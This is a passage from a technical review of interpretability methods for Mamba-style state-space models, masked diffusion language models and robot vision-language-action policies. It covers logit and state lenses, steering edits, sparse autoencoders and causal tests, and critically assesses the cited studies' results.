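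x′ = x + |x · a| (b − a)

The two edits differ most when the amount of the old concept is negative. In this example, the first coordinate represents "Canada" and the second "Brazil", and the aim is to replace Canada with Brazil.

| Before the edit | After coordinate exchange | After sign-guarded steering |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| (−3, 1) | (1, −3) | (−6, 4) |

In the second row, the state already contained more "Brazil" than "Canada", so swapping them made "Brazil" weaker. The absolute value in the sign-guarded steering formula prevents this.

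The researchers used both edits on two tasks. In the naming task, the model answers a request such as "Name a country", and the edit succeeds if the new country enters the top five tokens. In the two-step task, the model must use the new concept. For example, if the edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about Einstein's first name, the answer should become "Isaac". The table counts successful edits. The edits changed both the memory and the residual stream, except in Pythia, which has only a residual stream.

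| Model | Naming, exchange | Naming, sign-guarded | Two-step, exchange (of 90) | Two-step, sign-guarded (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 85 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 6 | 4 |
| Mamba-2 | 114 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 7 | 6 |
| Mamba-3 | 207 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 6 | 0 |
| Nemotron | 130 of 621 | 621 of 621 | 15 | 1 |
| Pythia | 242 of 399 | 298 of 399 | 5 | 2 |

Sign-guarded steering was very effective at making Mamba-2 name the new concept. It put the concept in first place in 314 trials, and editing only the memory still succeeded in 258. Random edits of the same size almost never worked, and reversing the direction of the memory edit never did. However, steering and coordinate exchange are not matched for strength, so some of steering's advantage may come from larger edits.

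The same edits rarely changed the answer to a two-step question. After sign-guarded steering, the models often just gave the edited concept, such as "Newton" instead of "Isaac" (37 to 74 of the 90 trials, depending on the model). The lens directions come from the derivatives of the output, so pushing along them makes the model more likely to output a word. To answer "Isaac", the model must treat Newton as the subject of the question, and the edit may not make it do that.

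The low scores are partly due to weak models. Before any edit, the models answered only 19 to 49 of the 90 questions correctly. All 15 of Nemotron's successes with coordinate exchange were on the 49 questions it could already answer.

Mamba-3 is a partial exception. When the researchers applied sign-guarded steering only to its memory, it gave the requested answer in 16 trials, compared with 1 for random edits. When they also edited the residual stream, the number fell to 0. In one trial, the edit replaced the elephant with a snake in a question about the elephant's nose. Editing the memory alone gave the requested answer, "tongue", while editing both gave "snake". The residual edit may have pushed "snake" into the output before the model could use it.

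In Mamba-2, the state lens scored higher than the residual lenses on all six tasks, but there is little sign that two-step answers depend on the information it finds. Removing the ten token directions that best described each memory state in the middle half of the layers left all 37 correct answers intact. A similar edit to the second loop of Ouro left only 6 of 42 answers correct. The residual stream may have held another copy of the information, or ten directions may be too small a part of such a large memory.

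The models also differed in whether they could report a concept that the researchers had injected into the memory. Nemotron ranked the right word first in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, but Mamba-2 did so only 4 times and Mamba-1 never did. Nemotron also never did so when the researchers injected the concept into the residual stream instead. The prompt already contained the start of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about the word", so the models only had to supply the word. But the result still weakens the suggestion from the looped-transformer study that models can report injected concepts only if training applies the output matrix at every loop.

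### Changing what the memory stores

Yarden and colleagues provide better evidence that Mamba relies on its memory. They gave two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name to look up and then a phone book. Since the name came first, the models had to remember only one number. They still often failed when the phone book was long, but putting a marker such as "target" before the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model.

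The researchers then ran the unmarked version with the selection gates from the marked version at the ten digits of the right number. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked version. Giving the marked version the unmarked version's gates at those digits lowered its accuracy to the unmarked level. Strengthening the gates there made the models almost perfectly accurate. The prompt's wording did not change, so how strongly a layer writes the number into its memory evidently determines whether the model can retrieve it. This test, unlike an edit along a lens direction, does not require knowing how the memory represents the number.

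The experiments also help explain when the memory should be readable. Without a marker, linear probes could reliably identify the right entry from the hidden states only after about ten layers, and the gates reflected this only several layers later. By then, many of the layers that matter for retrieval had already failed to store the number properly. So if a lens finds nothing in an early layer's memory, the information may really be missing.

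### The unread attention cache in Nemotron

The Mamba models in the lens study are small, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, and the test counts only concepts that fit into a single token. Nemotron-3.5 has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. But it combines Mamba-2 layers with attention layers, which store information about earlier tokens in a separate cache. Wang and Reid did not read this cache, so their joint readout of Nemotron is incomplete. This readout beat the Jacobian lens on four of the six tasks.

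The missing part could be important. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that remove either the attention cache or the recurrent memory. Models without the cache could no longer report the value paired with a given key, while those without the recurrent memory lost the language, persona and tone they were supposed to use. If Nemotron is similar, its exact facts may be mostly in the cache. This would fit the state lens finding only 3.1 words on the word lists, although Nemotron's training also differs from that of the other models.

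### Nearest neighbours and other readings of the memory

No one seems to have published a nearest-neighbour reading of a state-space model's memory. Nearest-neighbour readings of recurrent networks date back to at least *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2019), which compared each occurrence of a word with its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. But that paper used the outputs of the network's layers, not a separate memory.

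Raw memories may be too similar for nearest-neighbour search to work. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, compared the final memories of a small Mamba model after unrelated sentences about cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets. The average cosine similarity was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree, so a search by cosine would have to rank its results on tiny differences.

The memories still contain some information about the sentences, because a classifier trained on them recognised the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, although it failed completely at judging whether sentences were grammatical. Wagh and Singh averaged the memory over the dimension that Cₜ reads from, which gives every stored item the same weight and probably blurs them together. Using the full memory and subtracting its average over many sentences would be a fairer test of nearest-neighbour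 reading.

The memory is also hard to label with a single word, because it combines everything the model has read so far. LatentLens can label a hidden state this way because the state belongs to one position. The memory's nearest neighbour would at best be a text with similar content. It might be better to compare the update that a single token adds to the memory, Bₜxₜ. Researchers could store these updates for words in sentences and search among them.

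Sparse autoencoders already work on such updates. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained one to represent updates with a learned set of small matrices, then replaced a model's own update with the best-matching matrix. In Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, this changed the model's output less than deleting the update did in 92.4% of cases. The figure for a small Mamba-2 model was 88.1%. For Gated DeltaNet, Young also derived a formula for how much an added matrix changes a token's score at a later position:

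change in score ≈ G × (w · q) × (v · u)

G is the fraction of the memory that has survived, w · q measures how well the stored key w matches the later token's read vector q, and v · u is the logit lens applied to the stored content v, with u as the token's unembedding vector. The formula predicted the measured changes very accurately in Gated DeltaNet but failed in Mamba-2, as did attempts to steer Mamba-2's text this way. The learned matrices are also unstable, since fewer than 1% of them reappeared when training started from a different random seed. (Young describes the steering in Gated DeltaNet as apparently the first through a recurrent memory, but Paulo and colleagues had done this with RWKV two years earlier.)

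Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained a second Mamba model to reproduce the whole text a first model had read, starting from the first model's memory. For a model with 130 million parameters, the overlap with the original text fell from 98.6% for 4 tokens to 66.6% for 256 tokens. In news text, the reconstruction left out 50.8% of numbers, and in one example it replaced "42" with "57".

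The second model is a language model, so it can fill gaps with plausible words. A common phrase in the reconstruction may therefore not have come from the memory. Numbers are harder to guess, which may partly explain why they seem to be forgotten more often.

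## Diffusion language models: reading across layers and denoising steps

The language models covered so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, known as denoising steps. Researchers can therefore read each position after every layer and at every step, including steps at which the position has no word yet. (Some robot policies denoise movements in a similar way.)

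### Filling in a masked text

Most of these models are trained on text in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced with a special mask token, and they learn to recover the originals. To write a 128-token answer, the model starts with 128 masks and repeats three steps.

1. Run the transformer on the prompt and the current answer, which gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary at every masked position.
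2. Choose which positions to fill. One common rule, described in *ReMaRL* (2026), takes those whose proposed tokens have the highest probabilities.
3. Put the proposed tokens in those positions and leave the rest masked.

In standard diffusion language models, a token stays fixed once it is in place (*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). Each position can draw on the words on both sides of it.

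A model with 32 layers and 64 denoising steps produces 2,048 hidden states for each position. In "The ___ chased the ___", both blanks start from the same embedding, because the embedding matrix has only one row for the mask token. EmbeddingLens could return only the mask token for that embedding. Any word that a later state encodes must come from the model's processing of the surrounding text.

### The Diffusion Logit Lens

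Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, applied the logit lens at every layer ℓ and step t, and named the result the Diffusion Logit Lens. Its basic version takes the top token without the model's final normalisation:

ŷ(ℓ, t) = the token v with the highest h(ℓ, t) · uᵥ

Agreement is the share of positions where the token the lens reads from the hidden state matches the token in the finished text. Calculating it for every layer and denoising step gives a grid that shows when and at what depth the model's choices become readable. Because the comparison is with the model's own output, a wrong answer counts as a match if the lens finds it early.

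The study covers four models. MDLM and SEDD share a small GPT-2 architecture and the same training text, but MDLM learns to predict masked tokens, while SEDD learns ratios between the probabilities of different tokens. DREAM-7B started as Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model, and LLaDA-8B was trained from scratch with masked diffusion.

| Model | Parameters | Texts | Steps | Depths read | Best agreement, basic lens (%) | Best agreement, noise-conditioned lens (%) |
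|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 200 | 128 | 13 | 8 | 87 |
| SEDD | 124 million | 200 | 256 | 13 | 72 | 86 |
| DREAM | 7 billion | 100 | 64 | 15 | 93 | – |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 64 | 64 | 17 | 100 | – |

### Noise levels and a shift by one position

MDLM and SEDD receive the noise level σ as an extra input. It is a number that rises with the share of masked tokens. Their final normalisation depends on it:

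score(v) = (a(σ) ⊙ Norm(h) + b(σ)) · uᵥ

Here a(σ) and b(σ) are vectors computed from the noise level, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Suppose the normalised state is (1, 2), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "of". The basic lens returns "of". If a(σ) is (3, 0.5) and b(σ) is zero, the state becomes (3, 1) and the model's top token is "cat". At another noise level, the same state could give "of".

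Zhou and colleagues conclude from MDLM's jump from 8% to 87% that its hidden states are essentially unreadable without the noise level. The comparison does not quite show this, because the basic lens omits the whole normalisation, not just the part that depends on σ. Applying the full formula with a wrong noise level would be a better test. If a fixed σ worked almost as well, the improvement would come from the rescaling rather than from knowing the noise level. SEDD's 72% also shows that the hidden states of a noise-conditioned model can be largely readable without the noise level.

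LLaDA has no noise input, and the number of masks in its text already indicates how much is missing. DREAM needs a different correction because each of its states still predicts the token at the next position, as in Qwen2.5. The correct comparison for its state at position 7 is therefore the finished token at position 8. Without this shift, a perfect prediction would usually count as an error.

### Gradual and sharp predictions

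In MDLM, agreement rises gradually with both depth and steps. The table shows it in percent for the noise-conditioned lens.

| Step | Block 0 | Block 5 | Block 8 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 11.3 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 60.1 |
| 127 | 20.9 | 54.9 | 77.4 | 86.9 |

The low values at step 0 are unavoidable because MDLM takes no prompt, so its input at that step is all masks. Always guessing a very common token might do about as well.

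Part of the rise over the steps comes from the growing share of visible positions. A lens that identifies every visible word but only 20% of the masked ones would show 28% agreement when a tenth of the text is visible and 92% when nine tenths are, without improving at either task. Measuring masked positions separately avoids this problem. In MDLM's last block, agreement at masked positions rises from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the last, so the predictions do improve as the text fills up. For visible positions, Zhou and colleagues report more than 80% agreement from block 5 onwards. That is hard to reconcile with the 54.9% in the table, since nearly all positions should be visible by the last step.

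SEDD shows a similar gradual pattern. In the two large models, the readings start to match the output abruptly, about six layers before the end (layer 22 of 28 in DREAM and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA). The number of depths suggests that the researchers read only every second layer of these models, so these positions are approximate. MDLM already reaches 55% agreement about halfway through its network, so the large models' extra layers don't fully explain the difference.

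Scale is the obvious explanation, but four models are too few to establish it. Both small models have 12 layers and noise conditioning. Both large ones have about 30 layers, and the researchers read them only with the basic lens. Starting from a left-to-right model does not seem to be the cause, because LLaDA did not start from one and still has a boundary. The training objective is not an obvious cause either, since LLaDA and MDLM both learned to predict masked tokens. A simple check on the lens would be to read SEDD with the basic version, which works fairly well on it. If SEDD's grid is still gradual, the choice of lens probably does not explain the contrast.

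### What happens before the boundary

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, read the hidden states of LLaDA-8B-Instruct with the final normalisation included. They used ten grade-school word problems, each with 128 answer tokens and 64 denoising steps. Early layers again predicted the final tokens poorly, and predictions improved most clearly in the last few layers. The missing normalisation alone therefore does not explain LLaDA's late boundary.

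The hidden states themselves change more smoothly. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees, so the states can still change a lot over several layers. But counting only top tokens can also make a steady change look abrupt. If the right word's score rises from 1 to 5 in equal steps over five layers while a competitor stays at 3.5, the right word becomes the top token at the fourth layer. If this happens at similar depths for most positions, the grid will show a sharp boundary.

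Zhou and colleagues list only the layers from 26 onwards as contributing to LLaDA's predictions. Zhong and colleagues got a different result when they replaced groups of four layers with a direct connection and measured how many of the ten problems the model still solved.

| Layers removed | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| 1–4 | 0 |
| 15–18 | 30 |
| 29–32 | 10 |

Each problem is worth 10 points, so these figures are rough. Removing layers, like zeroing a vector, can also disrupt the model in other ways. Still, layers 15–18 seem to perform necessary computation well before the answer appears in the lens output.

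That work may take place at other positions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing, which restores a hidden state from an intact run and measures how much this brings back the right answer. In 432 cases with DREAM, restoring the states of the subject, such as the name of a country, had the strongest effect around layer 5, and the effect stayed elevated until about layer 20. The masked position became more important only in the top layers. At least for facts, the lens may show nothing at the masked position in the middle layers because the information has not arrived there.

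The boundary is also an average over many tokens. In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the last layers agreed on the final prediction at masked digits in arithmetic solutions. Some predictions in DREAM ranked first in at least the last nine layers, so they settled slightly before the boundary at layer 22.

These early predictions were also more reliable. Among predictions to which DREAM gave a final probability between 0.6 and 0.9, those that had led for only two layers were wrong 14–46% of the time, depending on how far their probability had dropped from its peak. The error rate was only 2–7% for those that had led for nine or more layers. The layer readings therefore contain information about correctness that the final probability does not.

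He and colleagues use this to decide which blanks a model can safely fill at the same time. The practical gain over using confidence alone is modest. With LLaDA on word problems, their block-wise version generated 38.6 tokens per second with 75.7% accuracy, compared with 35.6 tokens per second and 76.4% for an existing confidence-based method.

### From one step to the next

Hidden states change little between neighbouring denoising steps. Zhong and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.96–0.99 between LLaDA's final-layer states at consecutive steps. *CAI-DLLM* (2026) reports that states in layers 0–8 change by only 2–3% from one step to the next, and that states in deeper layers change more. A grid with 64 steps therefore contains far fewer than 64 independent readings.

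This similarity arises even though standard decoding discards the hidden states after every step and passes on only the tokens. If "Paris" is readable at a blank in step 10 but the decoder does not fill that blank, the model has to compute the word again in step 11. An edit to a hidden state in step 10 can affect later steps only by changing which tokens the decoder writes, so a causal test has to repeat the edit at later steps or track those tokens.

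Zhong and colleagues tested whether the discarded states are useful by training LLaDA to use the final hidden states from the previous step. The base version scored 79.2% on word problems, compared with 71.3% after ordinary training on the same data. The instruction-tuned version scored 83.5%, compared with 83.2% after ordinary training, so most of its improvement came from the extra training.

Some information forms before the model settles on particular words. Zhou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the four models and looked for directions that distinguish sports from business articles, or positive from negative reviews. In MDLM, the sports directions reached half of their eventual change after 2% of the steps, while the positive-review directions took 23%. Each text had 1,024 tokens and was denoised over 1,024 steps, so about 20 tokens were visible at the 2% mark, which may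 be enough to indicate a topic. Early on, the sports directions were also more active at masked positions than at visible ones, so a masked position can encode that the text is about sports before the word that will fill it can be read with the lens.

Vocabulary projection gave some of these directions sensible labels. For one sports direction in MDLM, it returned "midfield", "winger" and "Championship", but for another it returned "dyl", "anooga" and "Sorceress". Strengthening 20 such directions per layer in LLaDA raised a classifier's average confidence that the text was about sports from 14% to 99%, but lowered the fluency rating from 3.6 to 2.9 out of 5. This is good evidence that the directions as a group affect the text's topic, but it does not test their labels, because the researchers had selected the directions by comparing articles.

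### What words in context would require

No one seems to have published a LatentLens-style test on a diffusion language model, so we have to infer its requirements from how these models work.

The first decision is how much of the reference text to mask. Complete sentences are the simplest choice, but a state from a half-masked answer may not resemble any state from a complete sentence. The autoencoder results suggest that some directions would carry over between masking levels better than others. In MDLM, the ability of most leading directions to separate the two kinds of text varied by less than 25% across five noise levels, but one review direction was 24 times as effective in heavily masked text as in nearly complete text.

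Storing references at several noise levels, each labelled with its level, would probably work best. A search could then show which level a state most resembles, just as LatentLens shows which layer a visual token most resembles. Five levels would make the index five times as large, although a tenth of the stored states worked about as well in the image study. The short image descriptions would be a poor corpus, because masking half of a five-word phrase leaves very little context. For MDLM and SEDD, the noise level given to the model would also have to match the share of tokens masked.

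Masked positions could also serve as references, since the researcher knows which word each mask replaced. But that word may be a bad label for the state. In "stone tower with gold ___", the masked word might be "clocks" while the state encodes "trim". Labelling the state with the model's own prediction would avoid this mismatch but would largely reproduce the logit lens. A compromise is to keep only masked references for which the model gives the original word a high probability, although this favours predictable words.

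Visible words alone may be poor references for masked positions, which all start from the same embedding. If the masked states keep a large common component, they may resemble one another more than they resemble any visible word. Subtracting the average masked state for each layer and noise level should reduce this effect. In DREAM, researchers would also have to choose whether to label a state with the word at its own position or with the next word, which it predicts.

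A first experiment could mask known words in new texts, retrieve neighbours for each blank, and check whether the neighbours' labels match the words the model eventually fills in. Neighbours retrieved for a different blank in the same text would be a suitable control, because they would share the text's topic and noise level.

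## Robot policies: reading states whose output is movement

A robot policy computes a robot's next movement from camera images and, usually, the state of the robot's joints. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which developers make by further training a vision-language model to imitate recorded demonstrations. The model takes in images and an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", and outputs movements. The images enter as visual tokens, as in the vision-language models above.

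### From an instruction to a movement

One step of a robot arm is often seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, outputs them as seven action tokens. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and assigns each bin one of 256 rarely used tokens in its vocabulary. With a range from −1 to 1, each bin would be about 0.008 wide. All seven numbers share these tokens, so the same token can stand for an upward movement or a rotation, depending on its place in the sequence.

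π0.5 produces continuous movements instead. A second, smaller transformer called the action expert starts from random numbers and turns them into the next several movements over ten denoising steps, while its attention blocks read from the vision-language model. *VOTE* (2025) describes a third design, in which the model generates one special token and a small network converts that token's final hidden state into several movements at once.

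Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, argue that the logit lens does not transfer to these models because actions lie outside the language vocabulary. This is true of π0.5's action expert, whose hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, while the vision-language model's unembedding matrix only takes states with 2,048. The claim is too strong for OpenVLA, because its action tokens are part of the vocabulary and its hidden states can still be projected onto words.

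### Finding words in the weights

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, kept the vocabulary but applied it to the model's weights. The output of a feed-forward block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The activation fᵢ(x) depends on the input, while the value vector wᵢ is fixed. The block adds the sum of the value vectors, weighted by their activations, to the residual stream, so one can project each wᵢ onto the vocabulary just as one would a hidden state. The resulting label describes what the block can add to the stream, not what a particular hidden state contains.

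The researchers took ten random value vectors from each layer of π0-FAST, an earlier relative of π0.5 that outputs action tokens, and did the same for PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built from. They counted a vector as patterned if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens had something in common. The rates were similar in both models. One vector in layer 15 of the robot model, for example, had "tough", "strength" and "strong" among its top tokens. Robot training had therefore not erased these word patterns, but they could be left over from PaliGemma's training.

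Action tokens made up at least a few percent of the top 100 tokens in every layer of both OpenVLA and π0-FAST. In OpenVLA, 256 of about 32,000 tokens are action tokens, so they would make up about 0.8% of a random selection. Both models evidently start preparing movements well before their last layers.

Häon and colleagues tested whether the labels relate to how the robot moves by selecting groups of value vectors with similar labels and fixing their activations at a constant value. They ran OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with ten attempts at each. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group, and 148.5% further in the most extreme setting.

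They report p < 0.001 for all ten comparisons, but the standardised effect sizes range from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one difference was apparently in the wrong direction. An effect of −0.09 would rarely be significant with 100 attempts. The test probably treated single time steps as independent observations, which would make the p-values far too small.

They also strengthened vectors labelled "up" in the early layers, the late layers or all layers. The average displacement was 0.007, 0.086 and 0.098. (This is displacement along the y-axis. LIBERO's simulator normally uses z for height, so it is unclear whether the gripper rose.)

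In tests on a real UR5 arm, six value vectors in π0-FAST were edited at a time, with ten runs per condition. Strengthening "low" vectors gave the lowest paths when the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, and strengthening "slow" vectors gave the smallest steps in a task that involved moving a toy seal. Strengthening "high" vectors, "fast" vectors or a random set made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited movements, while the program recorded what each edited model would have done.

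Adding words to the instruction had a weaker effect than editing the vectors. But the reworded instructions were phrases such as "low place penguin in basket", and a normal sentence might have worked better.

These edits change the predicted movements, though not necessarily through the meaning of "slow". The top ten tokens for one of the six "slow" vectors included four action tokens as well as "slow" and "slowly". Strengthening that vector raises the scores of those four movements directly. Removing the action-token part of each vector before the edit would show whether the rest still slows the arm.

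Jin and colleagues tried the method on π0.5 with a different robot and task. They strengthened six vectors for "red" or six for "yellow" and told the arm to approach the chips on the table, without naming a colour. The edits did not consistently move the arm towards chips of the intended colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Instructions that named the colour worked better. This is not a strict replication, because choosing a coloured object is harder than changing speed, and edits to π0.5's vision-language model affect movement only through the action expert.

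### Reading a state as a movement

A second approach replaces the vocabulary with the policy's own output. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies an "action lens" to four policies that generate movements by denoising. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are vision-language-action models, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict future camera images.

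1. Take the hidden states at the action positions after layer l of denoising step s.
2. Apply the policy's own final normalisation and output matrix. This gives the direction in which to change the current, still noisy movement.
3. Multiply the result by the step size and add it to the noisy movement.

In symbols:

a(s, l) = x(s) + Δ(s) · R(h(s, l))

Here x(s) is the noisy movement, Δ(s) the step size and R the frozen output operations. The result is the movement the policy would have at the end of this denoising step if the remaining layers added nothing. It is an array of numbers, for example 10 × 7, with seven numbers for each of ten future steps of the arm.

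Since the numbers have no labels, Jiang and colleagues compared the readings for different instructions given with the same images. They averaged the squared differences over all d coordinates:

D = |a_new − a_original|² / d

The new instruction named an object that was not in the scene, named another visible object, or was a random sentence built from templates that can produce, for example, "Please inspect the purple volcano carefully." In all four policies, random sentences generally changed the readings most, followed by instructions naming visible objects and then those naming absent ones, so the intermediate states do respond to the instruction.

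This evidence comes from only one successful run per policy. Random sentences also change more words, so their larger effect is unsurprising. The differences mostly grew over the denoising steps, but part of this growth may come from the formula itself. All instructions start from the same noise, but after the first step each has its own x(s), so earlier differences remain in the reading even if the current hidden states add nothing. Giving both instructions the same x(s) at every step would isolate the contribution of the hidden states.

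The measure also discards the direction of a difference. Suppose the original reading for three coordinates is (0.2, 0, −0.1), where a positive second coordinate means movement to the left. Readings of (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.3, −0.1) both give D = 0.03, although the first moves the gripper towards an object on the left and the other moves it away. A vocabulary projection would at least produce words that a person could check.

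Comparing the gripper's predicted path with the positions of the objects could recover some of the meaning. If the path read after layer 10 led to the milk and the path read after layer 18 led to the ketchup, the policy would have switched away from the instructed target between those layers. Jiang and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Policies that pick up the wrong object

The behaviour of the four policies shows why direction matters. Each scene in LIBERO-Object contains several groceries, and the original instruction names one to put in the basket. Jiang and colleagues replaced that name with that of another object in the same scene. The table shows, in percent, how often each policy tried to pick up either object and how often it completed the task.

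| Policy | Setting | New target, tried | New target, completed | Original target, tried | Original target, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
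| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

All four policies succeed in over 98% of simulated trials with the original instructions, so an ordinary evaluation would not reveal the problem. Changing the instruction also changes the hidden states computed from it, so the experiment is already a causal test of the instruction as a whole. It shows that the named object has little influence on which object the robot picks up.

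The policies can still depend on language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks differ mainly in their goals, the success rates of all four policies fell to between 4% and 12%. The training data probably explains the difference. A policy can learn the task from the image alone if a scene always comes with the same target, but it has to use the instruction if one scene allows several tasks.

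In π0.5 and GR00T, linear probes identified the new target almost perfectly from the hidden states at the instruction's positions. The policies therefore don't erase the target's name, but the name is in the instruction, so a classifier could succeed with little more than the word embeddings. A probe on the action positions would be more useful because it could show whether the name reaches the part of the model that computes the movement.

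Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action expert's attention. For π0.5, its share was 26–28% in LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and about 2% in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with two arms. They call these contributions weak, but an instruction has far fewer tokens than the images, so the share of about a quarter in LIBERO is not obviously small.

In one example, Jiang and colleagues changed the target from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce. Attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce. Fine-tuning had also changed the middle layers of π0.5, where the instruction's hidden states had grouped mostly by target and now grouped mostly by scene. Both observations fit the behaviour, but the researchers don't claim that either caused it.

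### The previous camera image

Some policies also receive earlier images, which raises the same question of whether they use the information they encode. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) used 250 pairs of images from recorded robot episodes to study two versions of Octo, which takes in the current and the previous image, and a third policy, CronusVLA.

In Octo-Small, a linear probe explained 39% of the variation in the previous scene. The previous and current images are usually very similar, so Liao and Cao subtracted whatever a probe on the current image could predict. The probe explained only 2% of what was left. The figure was similar in Octo-Base and about zero in CronusVLA. The probes tested only for the content of the previous image, so the models' states could still contain more abstract information, such as how far the task has progressed.

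The causal test replaced the hidden states of the previous image with those from another episode and measured the change in Octo-Small's movement. It was run with the current image intact and with it blacked out. On the test's scale, 0 means no effect and 1 is the effect of a full swap.

| Layer | Current image intact | Current image black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 |
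| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses the previous image only as a fallback, when the current one is almost completely missing. Their figures support the weaker claim that the previous image normally adds little new information, though a wrong one can still change the movement. In the early layers, swapping the previous image has a larger effect when the current one is blacked out, but at layer 0 the swap has about three quarters of that effect even when the current image is intact.

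From layer 6 onwards, swaps have little effect, although the probe can still read the previous scene there. A reading from these layers would be correct but largely irrelevant to the movement, as with readings from the late latent steps in the small CODI model.

CronusVLA responded in the opposite way, with an effect of 0.050 when the current image was intact and 0.036 when it was hidden. Inserting the previous image's state from another episode also moved CronusVLA's action towards that episode's action. Similar insertions in Octo moved the action towards the other episode's only modestly, if at all, and did not restore normal movement when the current image was black.

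### Sparse autoencoders and events in a robot's path

Jin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on OpenVLA and π0.5 and interpreted the learned features by what the robot was doing. They marked the points where the gripper's path changed direction, then grouped similar moments by camera image, robot state and progress through the task. A feature scored highly if its activity rose or fell sharply at these events.

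They tested the top directions by setting each one to zero in turn. For comparison, they also tested the directions with the highest average activity and a random set. The table shows the percentage of LIBERO tasks completed.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Event directions | Most active directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
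| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

In OpenVLA, timing identifies important directions better than average activity does. In the action expert, removing almost any highly active direction stops the robot from completing tasks, so we can learn little from this about what each direction represents. In both cases, success fell by nearly the same amount on tasks that were not used to choose the directions, so the directions may relate to movement in general.

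A policy can fail even when its hidden states are reconstructed accurately. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the hidden states, but the policy completed no tasks when it ran on the reproduced states. Jin and colleagues explain that small errors can change which action bins the policy chooses, and that these errors then accumulate as the robot moves. Their zeroing experiments avoid much of this problem because they keep the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

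Milder edits could change a movement without making the task fail. Increasing one direction in π0.5's action expert by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher than usual, and editing another direction in a different task made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher. All 50 trials succeeded. The first direction came from the random set, so a useful direction could be found without the event scores.

### Labelled moments as reference vectors

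Nearest-neighbour reading could use hidden states from annotated robot episodes as reference vectors, each with a label such as "closing the gripper on the milk" or "moving the bowl towards the plate". This could work even in an action expert, which has no vocabulary.

Jin and colleagues already have most of what a nearest-neighbour search requires. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each group of similar moments from OpenVLA's runs with a short phrase and a phase such as "contact" or "detach". But they used these labels only to inspect the results, not to search for similar hidden states. Jiang and colleagues cite work that trained probes to recover object and action states from OpenVLA. Probes need a list of properties chosen in advance, whereas a nearest-neighbour search could return any description in the annotations.

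The labels would have to come from what the robot did. If a policy picks up the ketchup after an instruction to take the milk, copying "milk" from the instruction would mislabel the stored state. For policies that denoise their movements, the search should compare states from the same denoising step, since early states are mostly noise.

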